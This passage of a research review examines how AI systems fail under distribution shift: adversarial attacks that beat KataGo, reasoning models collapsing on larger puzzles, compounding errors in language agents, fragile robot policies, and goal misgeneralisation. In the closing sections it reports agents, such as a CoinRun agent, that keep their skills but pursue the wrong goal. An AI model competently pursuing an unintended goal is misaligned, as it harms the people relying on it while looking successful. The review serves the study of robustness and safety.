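|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | Original | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10 million | Original | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on rings | 32 | Original | 0 of 50 games |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on rings | 4,096 | Retrained | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on rings | 4,096 | Retrained | 65% |
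| KataGo, May 2024, trained on rings | 65,536 | Retrained | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | Retrained | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | Retrained | 78% |

The defences stopped the adversary they were built against, but not a retrained one. They still made attacks harder. Another new adversary won 81% of games against the nine-round version when that version searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. More search also helps an undefended KataGo, but searching ten million positions takes more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

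The vision transformer's losses show that convolutional networks are not the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect the training method, because a program that plays only against itself may never learn to judge such rings. The newest KataGo network they tested dates from May 2024, so their results do not show how vulnerable later versions are.

### Meeting such failures without an adversary

A successful search proves that a failure exists but doesn't show how often it will occur in ordinary use. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited its flaw before they found it. For half of the images in the calculated table, some change of length 0.25 or less causes an error, while random noise of that length causes almost no additional errors. A failure can also become more frequent once it is public, because opponents can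 then seek it out, as Go players did.

Tests with random noise can make such failures look rarer than they are in use, because ordinary image processing changes images in ways that are not random. Ford and colleagues found an example by accident with an ImageNet classifier they had trained on noisy photographs. It labelled 57% of test photographs correctly under the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, but only 10% on the published files of the same test, which are compressed as JPEGs. People can barely see the difference between the two versions, and nobody had chosen the compression to cause errors. In one case, the classifier's answer changed from "space shuttle" with 99% confidence to "submarine" with 52%.

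## Language models on problems of increasing size

A problem can become harder by growing, as long division does with every extra digit. Unlike noise and adversarial changes, this growth adds to the work the task requires. A tester can use problem size as the severity scale for a language model and plot accuracy against it.

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, ran a widely debated test of this kind at Apple. They used four puzzles whose rules hardly change with size:

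| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of n disks to another peg, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^n − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents over a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for n = 3 |
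| Blocks World | Rearrange n stacked blocks into a given order | Roughly proportional to n |

The tests mainly used reasoning models, which write out long intermediate work before they answer. These were OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model derived from it, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model tried each puzzle 25 times at each size. A program checked every move, and an attempt failed if it contained a single illegal move.

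Accuracy declined as the puzzles grew and then dropped to near zero, at a size that depended on the model and the puzzle. On Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Similar models that did not write out their reasoning did as well or better on the smallest puzzles, but their accuracy collapsed earlier.

The models wrote longer reasoning as the puzzles grew, until accuracy was close to collapse. They then wrote less, although they were mostly far below their output limit. This drop was strong in o3-mini and weaker in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A model's owner could log the length of its reasoning and treat a drop as a warning, but only by comparing puzzles of different sizes.

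The models failed at about the same puzzle sizes even when the prompt gave a procedure for solving Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, so at least part of their difficulty was in carrying out a long procedure rather than finding one.

### How a constant error rate can look like a collapse

Each extra disk in Tower of Hanoi slightly more than doubles the number of moves required. Suppose a model has a 99.9% chance of making each move correctly, whatever the size of the puzzle, and never corrects a mistake. The table shows how often it would solve the puzzle and how much of the solution it would complete on average before its first mistake.

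| Disks | Moves | Whole solution correct | Share completed before first mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 94% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 88% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% | 78% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 63% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 13% | 43% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | 24% |

Each extra disk roughly squares the chance of success, so the curve drops steeply between nine and 12 disks. The number of disks is in effect a logarithmic scale for the number of moves, and the same results have no break point when plotted against moves.

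The scoring method also makes the decline steeper. From 8 to 12 disks, the pass/fail score falls by 75 points and the partial-credit score by 64, while accuracy per move stays at 99.9%.

Measuring puzzle size in disks also makes progress look smaller. If a new model makes a tenth as many errors per move, the length it completes half the time rises from 693 moves to 6,931, but only from about 9.4 disks to 12.8. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, objected that the Apple team had not compared its results with those expected from a fixed error rate per move. They calculated that even 99.99% accuracy per move gives only a 44% chance of solving 13 disks.

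However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's error rate per move seems to have risen with the size of the puzzle. At a constant rate, it would have made its first mistake about as far into a 12-disk puzzle as into a ten-disk one, but it got through more than 100 moves with ten disks and went wrong before move 50 with 12. It also solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. An error rate high enough to end a typical ten-disk attempt near move 100 would have spoiled about a fifth of the five-disk attempts.

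Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether the models failed because they pick each next word partly at random. When they made DeepSeek-R1 always pick the most probable word, it collapsed at eight disks, where it had solved 18.2% of attempts with random picking. They concluded that randomness was not the main cause. The test can't show much about whether accuracy falls gradually or abruptly, though, because there is only one standard Tower of Hanoi puzzle for each number of disks. A model that makes no random choices should give the same answer to it every time, so its accuracy at any size must be close to either 0 or 100%.

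### Output limits, impossible puzzles and programs

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) found a serious mistake in the original experiment. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had counted River Crossing cases with six or more pairs as failures, but these have no solution when the boat holds three. They removed these cases from a revised version. Their main result still held because most models' accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

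Lawsen also argued that the models reached their output limits. A move takes about ten tokens (words or word fragments), so a full solution exceeds a 64,000-token limit at around 12 or 13 disks. Lawsen acknowledged that most models collapsed before nine disks, but said they cut their answers short before reaching the limit, citing an output that stopped "to avoid making this too long". This could explain incomplete answers but not early wrong moves. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255.

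Lawsen then asked several models for a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, which takes 32,767 moves. Most answers were correct and took fewer than 5,000 tokens, although he ran only a few trials. The models evidently had access to the right procedure. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are probably in the training data, and that reproducing one is different from following its steps. The two results are compatible, because the models also failed when the prompt contained the procedure. Models are likely to fail when they have to write out thousands of steps, but may avoid the failure if they can write and run a program instead.

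Failures on River Crossing are harder to explain by the length of the solution. A model with 99.9% accuracy per move would solve an 11-move puzzle 99% of the time, and one with 94% accuracy would still solve it about half the time. Yet with three pairs, the first wrong move typically came around move four.

Khan and colleagues gave River Crossing to OpenAI's o4-mini. Without tools, it failed every nontrivial case and sometimes answered that a solvable puzzle was "logically impossible". Those answers were silent failures, because the same answer would have been correct for six pairs and a boat that holds three. When o4-mini could run Python code, it solved a puzzle with 20 pairs and a boat that holds four. Its first plan was wrong, but its simulation exposed the error and it switched methods. GPT-4o, also with Python, solved puzzles of up to five pairs but gave an invalid solution for 20 without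 detecting the error. These case studies of two models show that tools can help, but they don't measure how often.

### Errors that add up before they show

Each disk added to Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves in the shortest solution. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) avoided this doubling by keeping the number of disks at ten and varying only the number of moves they asked for. They shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorised solution would not help, stated the rule for choosing each move, and asked for the first c moves. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew.

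They attribute the drop to small errors in attention, the part of a language model that determines how much each earlier token affects the next one. At every step the model should attend to a few relevant tokens, but it also gives a little weight to irrelevant ones. The resulting errors add up as the text gets longer. The model outputs the nearest token, which is still the correct one while the total error is small. Once the total crosses a threshold, another token is nearer and the output is wrong.

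Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers. One is a noise rate r, and the other is q, the number of directions in which the errors can push the output. When q is 2, it simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − exp( −1 / (r × c²) ).

The table compares this curve with a constant error rate, with both set to 50% accuracy at 100 steps.

| Steps | Constant error rate | Errors that add up |
|---|---|---|
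| 25 | 84% | about 100% |
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |
| 400 | 6% | 4% |

When errors add up, accuracy plateaus and then drops more steeply, even on a linear axis. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks, including arithmetic and list reversal, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. It fitted most of the results well, but a constant error rate per token did not.

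The clearest exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy varied erratically with the length of the numbers. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model used different methods at different lengths. When the prompt prescribed one method, the model's accuracy followed the curve. They also reduced errors in multiplication by having the model attach a power of x to each digit to mark its place. With this prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt.

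They take the good fit as evidence that accumulated noise, rather than a breakdown of reasoning, causes the collapse. The success of the digit labels supports this explanation, because the labels should make the relevant tokens easier to pick out. The fit alone is weaker evidence, because a version of the formula with independent errors fitted about as well. The curves therefore don't determine exactly how the errors combine.

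### Searching for a route

Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, tested models on a task that requires search as well as following a known rule, but whose work grows only in proportion to its size. Each problem in their dataset, DeepRD, lists one-way links between numbered points, and the model must find a route from one point to another.

DeepRD measures difficulty by "lookahead", the number of rounds of outward search needed to tell which first link is right. If two roads leave the start and both continue for 100 links, a traveller must look about 100 links ahead to choose between them. DeepRD's problems have lookaheads from 2 to 800, with 2, 4, 8 or 16 roads leaving the start.

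All the models dropped abruptly to almost no correct routes. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini kept working at larger lookaheads than models without written reasoning, but they also failed at a lookahead of roughly 100 to 200, and at smaller ones when more roads left the start. The larger o3 found 10% of the routes at lookaheads of 300 and 512 when two roads left the start, and none when there were more. The reasoning models rarely reached their output limits, and like the models the Apple team tested, they tended to write less on the largest problems.

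An older test had not revealed this. On its hardest set of graphs, o3-mini found 99% of the routes and R1 found 96%, but those graphs had an average lookahead below 2.

DeepRD has only ten problems for each combination of lookahead and number of roads, so the exact shape of each drop is uncertain. With a single road and no choices to make, the models did better but still failed on long routes. When the prompt listed the links in the order of travel, the models were almost always right, even though the number of steps was the same. Length alone therefore cannot have caused the failures. Much of the difficulty must have been finding the next link in a long, shuffled list, which grows with the problem. A larger problem thus requires more steps and makes each step less reliable, so accuracy drops more steeply than it would with a constant error rate per step.

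R1's written reasoning fits this account. Rameshkumar and colleagues read 20 cases in which it wrongly answered that no route existed. In 15, it had overlooked a link partway along the route, and in five, one of the roads leaving the start. It then searched the wrong road correctly to the end. A single early slip was enough to make the final answer wrong, and the later steps did not reveal it to a reader.

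The same team turned the graphs into chains of facts such as "if someone is a cat, then they are a mammal" and asked only for the next step of a proof. Accuracy now collapsed at a lookahead of about 16 to 32. It settled near 50% with two possible next steps and near 25% with four, as expected from guessing.

This result limits how much pass/fail scoring can explain. In Tower of Hanoi, a model passes only if it gets thousands of visible moves right, so its chance of passing is the product of its chances on each move. Here the models gave one short answer, and accuracy still fell to chance. Errors can also compound here, however, because the model has to search through many facts before answering, and a mistake in this unscored work can make the answer wrong. Partial credit for the answer would not show where the mistake happened.

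Rameshkumar and colleagues also checked how often real problems are this large. In a big graph of facts from Wikidata, and in a pooled set of 24 other graphs, a lookahead of 100 is at the 99th percentile. A model that fails abruptly at 100 would therefore fail on only about one in a hundred random pairs of points, and its average accuracy would barely show the failure. Large problems are more common among mathematical proofs. In the NaturalProofs collection, about half the proofs are longer than 16 lines and a quarter are longer than 32, the range in which next-step accuracy collapsed. The comparison is loose, because a line of a written proof is not equivalent to a link in a synthetic graph. But when the researchers planted errors in real proofs, the models' accuracy in finding them also fell sharply as the proofs got longer. The models had trouble with some unaltered proofs too, so flaws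 in the collection may account for part of that decline.

### Two studies from April 2026

Patil, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tried to find out which aspect of a problem's size causes models to fail at algebra. They varied nine aspects one at a time, including how deeply the brackets are nested, how many steps depend on one another, and how many separate results a model has to keep track of. They tested the last of these with sums of single-digit products, such as 6×7 + 5×3 + 8×4.

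All seven models solved every sum of up to 12 products, but their accuracy collapsed between 20 and 30 products. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion weights, failed at the same point as Qwen3 235B, with 235 billion. Patil and colleagues conclude that the design of these models imposes a fixed limit on working memory, regardless of their size.

There are reasons to be cautious about this conclusion. The paper does not report how long the models' answers could be, and a shared limit might make them all fail at the same point. It states that each level had 50 problems, but scores such as 17% and 67% are impossible with that number, so some levels may have had far fewer. It also reports that GPT-4o Mini dropped from 100% on chains of four simple steps to 0% on chains of five. That is hard to reconcile with the model's perfect score on sums of 12 products, which take 23 operations.

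Patil and colleagues also found that Claude 3.5 Haiku never made a mistake when adding the same number up to 300 times, while Llama 3 8B failed from 25 repetitions onward. They report that Claude 3.5 Haiku replaced the addition with a multiplication, so the amount of work and the risk of error hardly grew with the number of terms.

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested newer models on nine puzzles, including Sudoku, Rubik's Cube and three of the Apple team's four. Each puzzle had five or more levels of difficulty. The break points varied widely:

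- On Tower of Hanoi, every model solved the two easiest levels, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 avoided total failure at level four.
- On a puzzle about measuring water with two jugs, every model was perfect up to level three. Only Gemini 3 Pro solved level four, and none solved level five.
- On a logic puzzle in which true-or-false values must satisfy many conditions at once, most models failed from level three. GPT-5 Pro was still perfect at level six.
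- On Rubik's Cube, only DeepSeek V3.2 solved level six.

No model was best at everything, so a model's break point on one puzzle poorly predicts its break point on another. Newer models also solved puzzles that older ones had failed. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro remained reliable on River Crossing at levels where Claude 3.7 Sonnet and others often collapsed.

Utsho and colleagues describe the drops as abrupt, but their method could make a gradual decline look abrupt. They define the collapse point as the place where accuracy falls fastest, and every declining curve has such a place. Their difficulty levels also aren't evenly spaced, so a steep drop between two levels may reflect a large increase in difficulty.

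They had expected real step-by-step reasoning to degrade gradually and pattern matching to fail abruptly. But in the Tower of Hanoi table, the accuracy of a system that is equally reliable at every move still falls from 60% to 2% when three disks are added. An abrupt drop therefore does not show whether a model is reasoning.

### Newer models, with and without tools

Most of the models in the original debate date from 2024 and 2025, and later ones are far more capable. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) tests two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, on a task designed to grow in only one respect.

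The model has to work out a hidden rule that turns a string of zeros and ones into a single output digit. The rule is a sequence of terms, each of which depends on three of 12 digits and can flip the output. The prompt gives the first g terms and 32 examples, and the model must identify the next term from 220 possibilities. To do so, it has to cancel the effect of all the known terms in each example. Only the cancelling gets longer as g increases, because the unknown part is always the same size.

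| Known terms | GPT-5.6 Sol, no tools | Claude Opus 4.8, no tools | GPT-5.6 Sol, running code | Claude Opus 4.8, running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

Without tools, the models still failed beyond some problem size, though that size had changed. A much smaller model, Qwen3 30B Thinking, collapsed by 31 known terms, and the two leading models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, failed somewhere between 15 and 127. The gap between those sizes is too wide to show whether they failed abruptly. If each known term added the same chance of error, a model with 3% accuracy at 127 terms would have 66% accuracy at 15. Claude Opus 4.8's result at 15 terms was close to that. GPT-5.6 Sol got ten out of ten, which a model with 66% accuracy would do less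 than 2% of the time, so its accuracy probably fell more steeply than a constant chance of error would predict.

With code, neither model had a break point in the tested range. Koplow and colleagues tested whether writing a program helped even if the computer didn't run it. They let smaller models solve a problem with 31 known terms by running code, left the working program in view, and then gave them the next problem without letting them run anything. Accuracy fell below 1%, and three chances to revise the answer did not help. Much as in the Tower of Hanoi experiments, the models could not carry out a correct procedure in writing even when they had it in front of them.

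Code is most useful when someone can state the task exactly. Rameshkumar and colleagues chose proofs in ordinary language partly because such proofs are harder to turn into a program. The tests with code do not cover these proofs.

### Whether a larger problem is off-distribution

A large problem may still be in-distribution, because similar problems may be common in the training data. These models' developers do not publish that data, so outsiders cannot count the ten-disk puzzles in it.

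In the Apple team's tests, models solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles that required about 100 moves but failed River Crossing puzzles that required about ten. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are scarce on the web, so the training data may have included few of them. If so, the models had more trouble with a short but unfamiliar puzzle than with a long, familiar one.

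The hidden-rule task helps separate the effect of unfamiliar content from that of the amount of work. Its rules are random, so even the small ones are very unlikely to have appeared in training. GPT-5.6 Sol solved the small ones but failed on the large ones, so unfamiliar content was not enough to cause failure, and the amount of work mattered. However, long calculations of this kind may also be rare in the training data, so unfamiliar length could still be a cause.

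Rameshkumar and colleagues believe that the limits arise because the problems in training are mostly small, as real graphs and proofs are. That is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if large problems were simply harder for these models, however familiar they were. A curve of accuracy against size combines the effects of familiarity and difficulty, and separating them requires control over what a model sees in training.

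## Agents and robots that act over many steps

In the tests on growing problems, the model received the whole problem at the start. An agent, a program that chooses one action after another, receives new input after each action, and that input depends partly on its actions so far. An early mistake can therefore put the agent in a situation that is rare in its training data, which makes further mistakes more likely.

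A robot arm might learn to pick up a cup from recordings of people doing it. The recordings rarely show the gripper ten centimetres to the left of the cup, because people seldom move it there. If the arm drifts there, its own error has caused a distribution shift without any change to the room. Its camera images and joint readings are now off-distribution, and its next movement may take it even further from the cup.

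To see how much this feedback can matter, suppose a robot that is on course makes an error in 0.1% of its steps. The table gives the average number of wrong steps in a task.

| Effect of an error | 100-step task | 200-step task |
|---|---|---|
| Later steps are unaffected | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| The robot recovers after five steps on average | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Every later step is also wrong | 4.9 | 18.8 |

When the robot never recovers, doubling the length of the task almost quadruples the number of wrong steps. But the chance of completing 100 steps without any error is 90% in every row. A pass/fail test that counts any error as failure therefore can't detect feedback, and the formula p^H leaves it out.

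### Language models that repeat their own errors

Sinha and colleagues measured this feedback in language models. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best, Qwen3 32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

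One mistake makes every later total wrong, so the researchers also scored each update separately. If a model correctly added 7 to a wrong total, that turn counted as correct. Accuracy on single turns still fell as the task went on.

The two likely causes were the growing length of the conversation and the growing number of the model's own mistakes in it. To separate them, the researchers rewrote the conversation history with a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, models with more than 200 billion weights were nearly perfect, so length alone barely reduced their accuracy. As the share of wrong answers rose, their accuracy fell. Because the researchers set that share themselves, this is good evidence that earlier errors cause later ones.

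Sinha and colleagues suggest that the models continue a text in the most likely way, as they learned to do in training. After a long series of wrong sums, another wrong sum is a likely continuation. The drifting robot arm fails because its situation is unfamiliar, but if Sinha and colleagues are right, the language model fails because it continues a familiar pattern.

Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering did not have this problem, even when every answer in the history was wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Deleting earlier turns helped models that do not reason first, but asking them to check their work did not fully solve the problem. The adding task is artificial, though the researchers also report the effect in simulated household tasks, web research and online shopping.

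### Losing track of the situation

An agent can also fail because its record of the situation no longer matches the world. *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (Song and Cai, 2026) studies when this happens. In its main task, StatefulPuzzle, an agent moves objects between rooms and containers in a required order. At each step, one language model call chooses an action and another updates a written record of where everything is. A simulator tracks the true locations, so the researchers could check the agent's record after every action.

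The experiment varied the number of rooms, containers and items to track (5, 10, 20 or 40) and the number of conditions that link each subgoal to the current situation (1, 2, 4 or 6), with 100 runs for each combination. The agent used Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It always succeeded with five things to track and never with 20 or 40. With ten, its success rate fell as the number of conditions rose.

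Song and Cai counted a drop as abrupt only if they had strong statistical evidence that the success rate fell by more than 30 percentage points between neighbouring cells. With 100 runs per cell, an observed drop of 35 points would not pass this test.

Simple arithmetic supports their contrast between abrupt collapse and a gradual build-up of errors for this puzzle. The agent's perfect score in 100 runs with five items to track is compatible with a true success rate of about 97%. If each extra item added the same independent risk of failure, that rate would fall to 0.97^4, or 89%, with 20 items. The agent's actual rate was zero, so the risk per item must have grown with the size of the puzzle.

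It is less clear how common such collapses are. The researchers chose StatefulPuzzle for their main test because, in a pilot study, it was the only candidate on which both models they tried declined steadily and dropped by at least 20 points, so it was likely to show large drops again. Success also fell to zero in two other tasks, navigation and chaining software tools, but the pattern was different in each. In the navigation task, for example, the number of conditions mattered much more.

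The grid is also coarse. Each puzzle size is double the one before, so a drop between 10 and 20 could be spread over ten extra things to track. A finer scan put the break point for Claude Haiku 4.5 at about 14. The estimates for three older models were about 10 for Llama 3 70B, 16 for GPT-4o and 19 for GPT-4o mini. Song and Cai conclude that stronger models fail later, but their estimates do not consistently support this, because GPT-4o mini has a later break point than GPT-4o despite being the smaller and weaker version.

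In runs that failed near the break point, the agent usually lost track of the situation before it attempted an impossible action. With Claude Haiku 4.5 on the main task, this happened in 78% of the runs, and in the other 22% both failures came at the same step. The median gap between the two failures was two steps in all three tasks. The agent's record of the situation became less accurate gradually, and its average agreement with the truth fell from 84% three steps before the first impossible action to 68% two steps before, 51% one step before and 39% at the action itself. A success rate that drops abruptly as puzzles grow can therefore come from runs that each go wrong over several steps.

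A monitor might be able to stop the agent within two steps, but the researchers detected the mismatch from the simulator's true record, which is unavailable when an agent is in ordinary use.

### Robot arms in changed surroundings

Vision-language-action models control robots directly. They take camera images and a written instruction, often along with readings from the robot's joints, and output movements. Most of them learn by imitating demonstrations. A common test is LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. Several models succeed on it more than 95% of the time.

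*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, changing one condition at a time. The table gives success rates for four of the models and the average for all ten.

| Model | Unchanged | New background | Moved camera | New starting pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 92.4% | 59.7% | 37.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3% | 92.5% | 16.8% | 43.7% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 80.0% | 4.3% | 50.3% |
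| π0 | 94.2% | 78.5% | 15.8% | 6.6% |
| Average of ten models | 90.6% | 67.5% | 28.5% | 30.5% |

Both versions of OpenVLA-OFT lost less than five points when the walls and table had new textures, which change much of the picture but leave every object where it was. Moving the camera changes where every object appears, so a movement that used to reach the bowl may now miss it. How different a scene looks is therefore a poor guide to how much success the robot will lose. However, some of the camera changes were large, moving the camera by as much as 75° around the scene.

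The test with new starting poses most resembles the drifting arm. Only the arm's initial position differed from the demonstrations, while the camera, objects and instruction stayed the same. π0's success rate fell from 94.2% to 6.6%. The drop would have been small if the robot could have steered back to a familiar path.

Rewording the instructions seemed to do much less harm. It lowered the ten models' scores by 25 points on average, compared with 62 for moving the camera, and lowered OpenVLA-OFT's by only 16. Fei and colleagues suspected that the instructions had little effect on what the models did, so they left the instructions blank. OpenVLA-OFT still did about as well on tasks that involve picking out an object, and its score fell a lot only on the longest tasks.

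They then asked for a different object in the same scene, for example tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. The success rate fell almost to zero, and the robot usually carried out the original task. The models had seemed robust to new wording because they were mostly ignoring the words. A test that rewords instructions without changing their meaning can't detect this, because a robot that ignores the instruction still passes.

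LIBERO-Plus also sorts its tasks into five difficulty levels based on how many of four models failed each task. Those models' success falls from level to level by construction, so the curves can't show whether robots fail gradually or abruptly.

### How robots fail as a change grows stronger

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines severity by the strength of the change itself. It tests seven models under 22 kinds of change at three severity levels, with 200 runs per level. The table shows how much of its normal success each model kept.

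| Change | Model | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | OpenVLA-OFT | 60.5% | 28.6% | 2.2% |
| Motion blur | π0.5 | 67.0% | 35.6% | 0.5% |
| Motion blur | TBD-VLA | about 68% | about 68% | about 68% |
| Distracting instruction | OpenVLA-OFT | 0.5% | near 0% | near 0% |

Under motion blur, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 lost about a third of their success at each level, which is closer to gradual than to abrupt failure. TBD-VLA lost about a third at the mildest level and nothing more at stronger levels, so the amount of blur probably did not determine its loss.

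A distracting instruction keeps the original request and adds one, two or three irrelevant clauses. Adding one clause made OpenVLA-OFT and another model, AVA-VLA, fail almost every time, while the other five models kept 60 to 73% of their success. The failure of those two models is as abrupt as this scale allows, because one clause is its smallest step.

This result complicates the finding that OpenVLA-OFT ignores its instructions, because a model that ignored them would also ignore the extra clause. Perhaps the model can choose a movement without the instruction, but an unfamiliar instruction still disturbs the signals inside the network. The two teams may also have used differently trained versions of the model.

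At the strongest level of disruption to the robots' readings of their own joints, three models kept 7% or less of their success. One of them, TBD-VLA, kept 0.5% at that level but 37.7% on average over all three levels, so it must have averaged about 56% at the other two. That drop is steep, but the steps between levels are very uneven. At the mildest level, one reading in ten was missing and the robot reused the previous value. At the strongest, every reading was replaced by zero. The other four models did about equally well at all three levels, which suggests that they can work from their cameras alone.

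Delayed commands hurt all seven models more as the delay grew from one step to three and then five. With a five-step delay, the models kept 16 to 45% of their normal success. A robot with delayed commands responds to a situation that has already changed, so its corrections arrive late and may push it further off course.

### Several changes at once

A robot in a real kitchen may face dim light, a shifted camera and worn joints at the same time. In *VLA-GAUGE*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026) combined changes from three categories: what the robot sees, where things are, and how accurately the arm carries out commands. Their robustness score is roughly the percentage of its normal success that a model keeps. The average score across 12 models was 16.5 with changes from one category, 8.5 with two and 2.9 with three.

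These scores show that the models cope very badly with difficult combinations, but they do not isolate the effect of adding a category, because the number of individual changes also grows, from two to four to eight. The combinations also do not build on one another, since the single-category one includes a new starting position for the arm that the other two leave out. And the researchers chose combinations because they badly hurt both of their screening models, so the scores are closer to a bad case than a typical one.

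Even a score of 2.9 doesn't prove that the changes make each other worse, because eight independent changes that each left 64% of a model's success would together leave 2.8%. To check for this kind of interaction, Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT on pairs of changes, with 2,000 runs for each condition. The model succeeded less often than it would have if the two changes had acted independently.

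To establish a combination failure, a tester needs more than a low score and has to repeat the same situation with each change alone and then with all of them together. In *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, Sawada and Kasahara (2026) tested six robot models this way. They placed each one in the same 400 starting situations under six separate changes and then under all six at once. The changes affected the camera position, lighting, starting pose, image quality, accuracy of movement and wording of the instruction.

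Success rates from separate tests can't replace this pairing. If a robot succeeds 75% of the time with a moved camera and 75% of the time in dim light, it may fail in the same quarter of situations or in two different quarters. The share of situations where it succeeds in both tests could therefore be anywhere from 50% to 75%. Neither test measures what happens when the camera moves and the light dims together.

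For a model called VLA-JEPA, 75% of the failures under all six mild changes were combination failures, in which the robot had succeeded under each change separately. Robots also sometimes failed under at least one separate change but succeeded under all six together. In the most affected test, 34.5% of situations switched in one direction or the other. In another test, 29% switched, but the two directions nearly cancelled out, so the problem barely showed in the overall success rate.

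Chance could account for some of the switching, because some models choose their movements partly at random. Sawada and Kasahara repeated these models' tests, and the rates changed by only a few percentage points. That doesn't fully rule out chance, since random failures would also recur at a steady rate. Repeated failures in the same situations would be stronger evidence against it.

Robots can also fail at new combinations of familiar objects and movements. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained a real robot arm to rotate a carrot and to move a banana back by five centimetres. Two existing models, π0.5 and OTTER, did both tasks almost perfectly, but both failed when asked to rotate the banana. A model that processed the object and the skill separately usually succeeded.

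### Skill in pursuit of the wrong goal

The training examples with the carrot and the banana were ambiguous because every instruction to rotate something came with a carrot. A robot that had learned "do the carrot movement" would do just as well on them as one that had learned to rotate things. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes the general problem, in which two goals can lead to identical behaviour during training but different behaviour off-distribution, even if every training label is correct.

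*Goal misgeneralisation* is a failure in which a system keeps its skills under a distribution shift but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) gives the best-known example. The researchers trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun using reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. The agent earned its reward by reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers put coins in random places, the agent still got past the obstacles but ignored the coin and ran to the end.

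*Institutional AI* (2026) describes a similar experiment with keys and chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agents still collected all the keys, although they needed only half of them.

A degradation curve can miss this kind of failure if it plots the wrong measure. In CoinRun, the share of levels the agent finishes would stay high while the share of coins it collects fell. Missed coins also have little to do with how strange a level looks. The two goals conflict in an ordinary-looking level if the coin is near the start, but not in an odd-looking one if the coin is at the end. Because the agent moves as skilfully as ever, an observer who doesn't know about the coin would see nothing wrong.

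Langosco and colleagues argue that this may be more dangerous than a loss of skill, because a capable agent can do far more harm than one that gets stuck. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds that the usual remedies could backfire. Suppose an agent plans by predicting the results of its actions and scoring how good they are. Improving poor predictions makes the agent more competent, but if its scoring is wrong, it will use the better predictions to reach the wrong goal more efficiently.

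A wrong goal can be hard to tell from a missing skill. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues (2022) extended the idea to any learning system. Under their definition, the system must have the abilities it needs for the intended goal but behave in a way that fits a different goal. The robot that picks up soup when someone asks for tomato sauce seems to meet this definition, but only if it was able to pick up the sauce. If it had learned only a fixed movement towards the soup, it lacked the skill to do so.

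In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied whether it is possible to predict which goal an agent will pursue. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular shape and colour, such as a red cross, in small mazes. Some agents then trained on a second object. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which one it reached first. Nothing in the training determined how an agent should choose between, say, a blue cross and a red ring.

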